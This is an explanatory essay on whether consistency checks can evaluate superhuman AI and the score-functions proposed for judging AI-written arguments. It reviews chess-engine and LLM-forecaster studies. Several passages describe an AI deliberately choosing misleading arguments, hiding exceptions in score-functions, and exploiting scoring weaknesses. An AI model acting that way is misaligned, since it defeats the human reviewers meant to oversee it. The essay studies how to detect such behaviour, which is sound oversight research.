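In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than people. It evaluates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). People often can't tell whether an evaluation is right, but they can tell that some pairs of positions should get the same one. For example, rotating the board shouldn't change the evaluation when there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

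| Positions that should get the same evaluation | Number tested | Difference above 0.05 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| White's and Black's positions swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | Below 0.01% |

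Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black made that move, the estimate fell to 0%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions before each evaluation made such failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

The search method also affected how often contradictions were found. The researchers replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which keeps altering the positions that produce the largest contradictions. With a stronger setting of the program, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of rotated or reflected positions, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%.

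A random search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a determined opponent would also find nothing. None of the 400,000 swapped positions produced a difference above 0.75, which suggests that fewer than about 1 in 130,000 such positions would. But an AI that wants to mislead people chooses its arguments deliberately, and it needs only one that works. Contradictory arguments are also harder to produce than rotated chessboards, because an AI has to write both arguments from scratch.

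The chess results also show that a judge can contradict itself and still be very good. Requiring perfect consistency might rule out score-functions that are right far more often than people are.

### Consistent but false

Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Every set is consistent, but only one is completely right. The fact that a score-function avoids contradictions therefore doesn't show that it rewards truth.

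John Wentworth raised this objection with Barstad in a comment below his own post, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). In the post, he argues that people who don't understand a job can't tell a good expert from a bad one. His example is a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Clients like this may not notice when they receive bad work, so they can't improve it by trial and error. Wentworth advises people who hope that AI will solve the problem of making AI safe to learn more about the problem themselves.

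One reply, made in a review of the post, is that people can often understand a good idea they could not have invented. Barstad's proposal relies on this, since reviewers only have to check small steps. Wentworth answered that the proposal fails if reviewers can't judge those steps accurately or recognise when they can't. He added that an AI might have information about which people are hard to fool with which arguments, but its operators would still have to get that information out of it and check that it was right.

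Barstad conceded the point about contradictions and offered three further kinds of evidence.

One way is to have AIs write arguments about what a program will output or what an experiment will show, which people could then check. People could also use existing experimental data that the AIs have not seen. If a high-scoring argument turned out to have a false conclusion, the AI that proposed the score-function would lose points, but the AI that wrote the argument would not. The writer would therefore have an incentive to exploit weaknesses in the scoring.

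Blinding makes this test more informative. A score-function that receives no information about an argument's subject can't detect whether anyone will be able to check the conclusion, so it can't be accurate only on the questions people can check. However, the prediction programs do see the text, and reviewers may be worse at judging subjects in which they never learn the answers.

Barstad also expects that if the limits on score-functions work as intended, different permitted functions will support the same conclusions, and stricter limits will make them agree more. Otherwise, AIs should be able to find permitted functions that support opposite answers.

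His remaining reply extends his comparison with a bowl that leaks only on Sunday afternoons. Even if a score-function with a secret exception were as easy to make as one without it, he says, the exception would not stay hidden, because both functions would get high marks and the search across functions would show that they disagree. The exception would go unnoticed only if the function containing it were *easier* to make than the other.

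### Mistakes that every reviewer makes

A common human mistake could be easier to build into a score-function than to correct. Suppose towns usually open bus lines after a year of unusually heavy traffic. Traffic would tend to return to normal the next year even without the bus line. Reviewers who overlook this will accept the argument that the bus line probably caused the fall in traffic and reject the argument that it did not. The score-function will then support only one answer to this question, but that answer may be wrong.

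Agreement among the score-functions is good evidence against a bias peculiar to one function. But it would not reveal the mistake, because the functions all rely on predictions of similar people and so would all inherit the same error.

Searching for contradictions could sometimes reveal that a high score went to a false conclusion. For example, an argument that a new bus line reduced a town's traffic might score highly. An AI might then point out that traffic also fell after busy years in towns that had not opened a bus line. If reviewers accepted this as evidence that the bus line made no difference, arguments for both conclusions would have high scores, so at least one high score would have gone to a false conclusion. Finding this contradiction requires data from other towns and reviewers who see why the data matter.

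Barstad suggests that later systems could predict how idealised people, more intelligent and rational than real reviewers, would answer. Such people might avoid the mistake, but they do not exist, so nobody could check the predictions against their answers.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Forecasting offers a way to check whether consistent answers are also true, because the outcomes eventually become known. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts that should be consistent with each other. For example, the chance that more than half of US senators will be women in 2035 and the chance that half or fewer will be should add up to 100%.

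They also told the models to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The table shows how often the forecasts were strongly inconsistent, meaning they scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
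| Bayes's rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped with opposite questions but not with the other two checks. Results on each of those worsened by only five cases, which could be chance. Still, a model that learns to pass one kind of check may not be more consistent in general.

Fluri and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it changed a refusal to an approval after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. They think the number was low because the model had only a few facts about each suspect and could follow simple rules. They add that its decisions were not necessarily correct.

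These tests did not measure accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did so with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. If a model gives an event a probability of p and its opposite a probability of q, this profit is

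−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give a profit of 0.01, which the researchers counted as a failed check. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but those forecasts give a profit of 0.057 because the formula penalises errors near certainty more heavily.

The researchers compared inconsistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. A high Brier score means poor accuracy, so a positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate. They left out models that did worse than always answering 50%.

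| Check | Correlation on questions from forecasting websites | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Different wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency was a useful sign of accuracy overall, but some checks were much better signs than others. Barstad's search for arguments on both sides most resembles the check on opposite events, where greater consistency went with lower accuracy on the news questions. The check on conditional probabilities was a much better sign of accuracy. A version for arguments might compare the scores for "A", "if A, then B" and "A and B".

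Some of the correlation arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a college-level knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. With a different measure of inconsistency, the ten checks combined correlated more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested only a limited range of forecasters, so the pattern may not hold for later ones.

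The correlations also come from models that nobody had optimised to pass these checks. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Similarly, when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model on its own comparisons of arguments, its verdicts became more consistent but no better. In Barstad's plan, AIs would compete to produce score-functions with low wiggle room, so a correlation found without such competition is weak support for his plan.

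Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose the checks it expects a forecaster to fail, much as Barstad's AIs would search for contradictions. The forecaster would then find it harder to prepare for particular questions, but one that always answers 50% would still pass every check on opposite events and different wordings.
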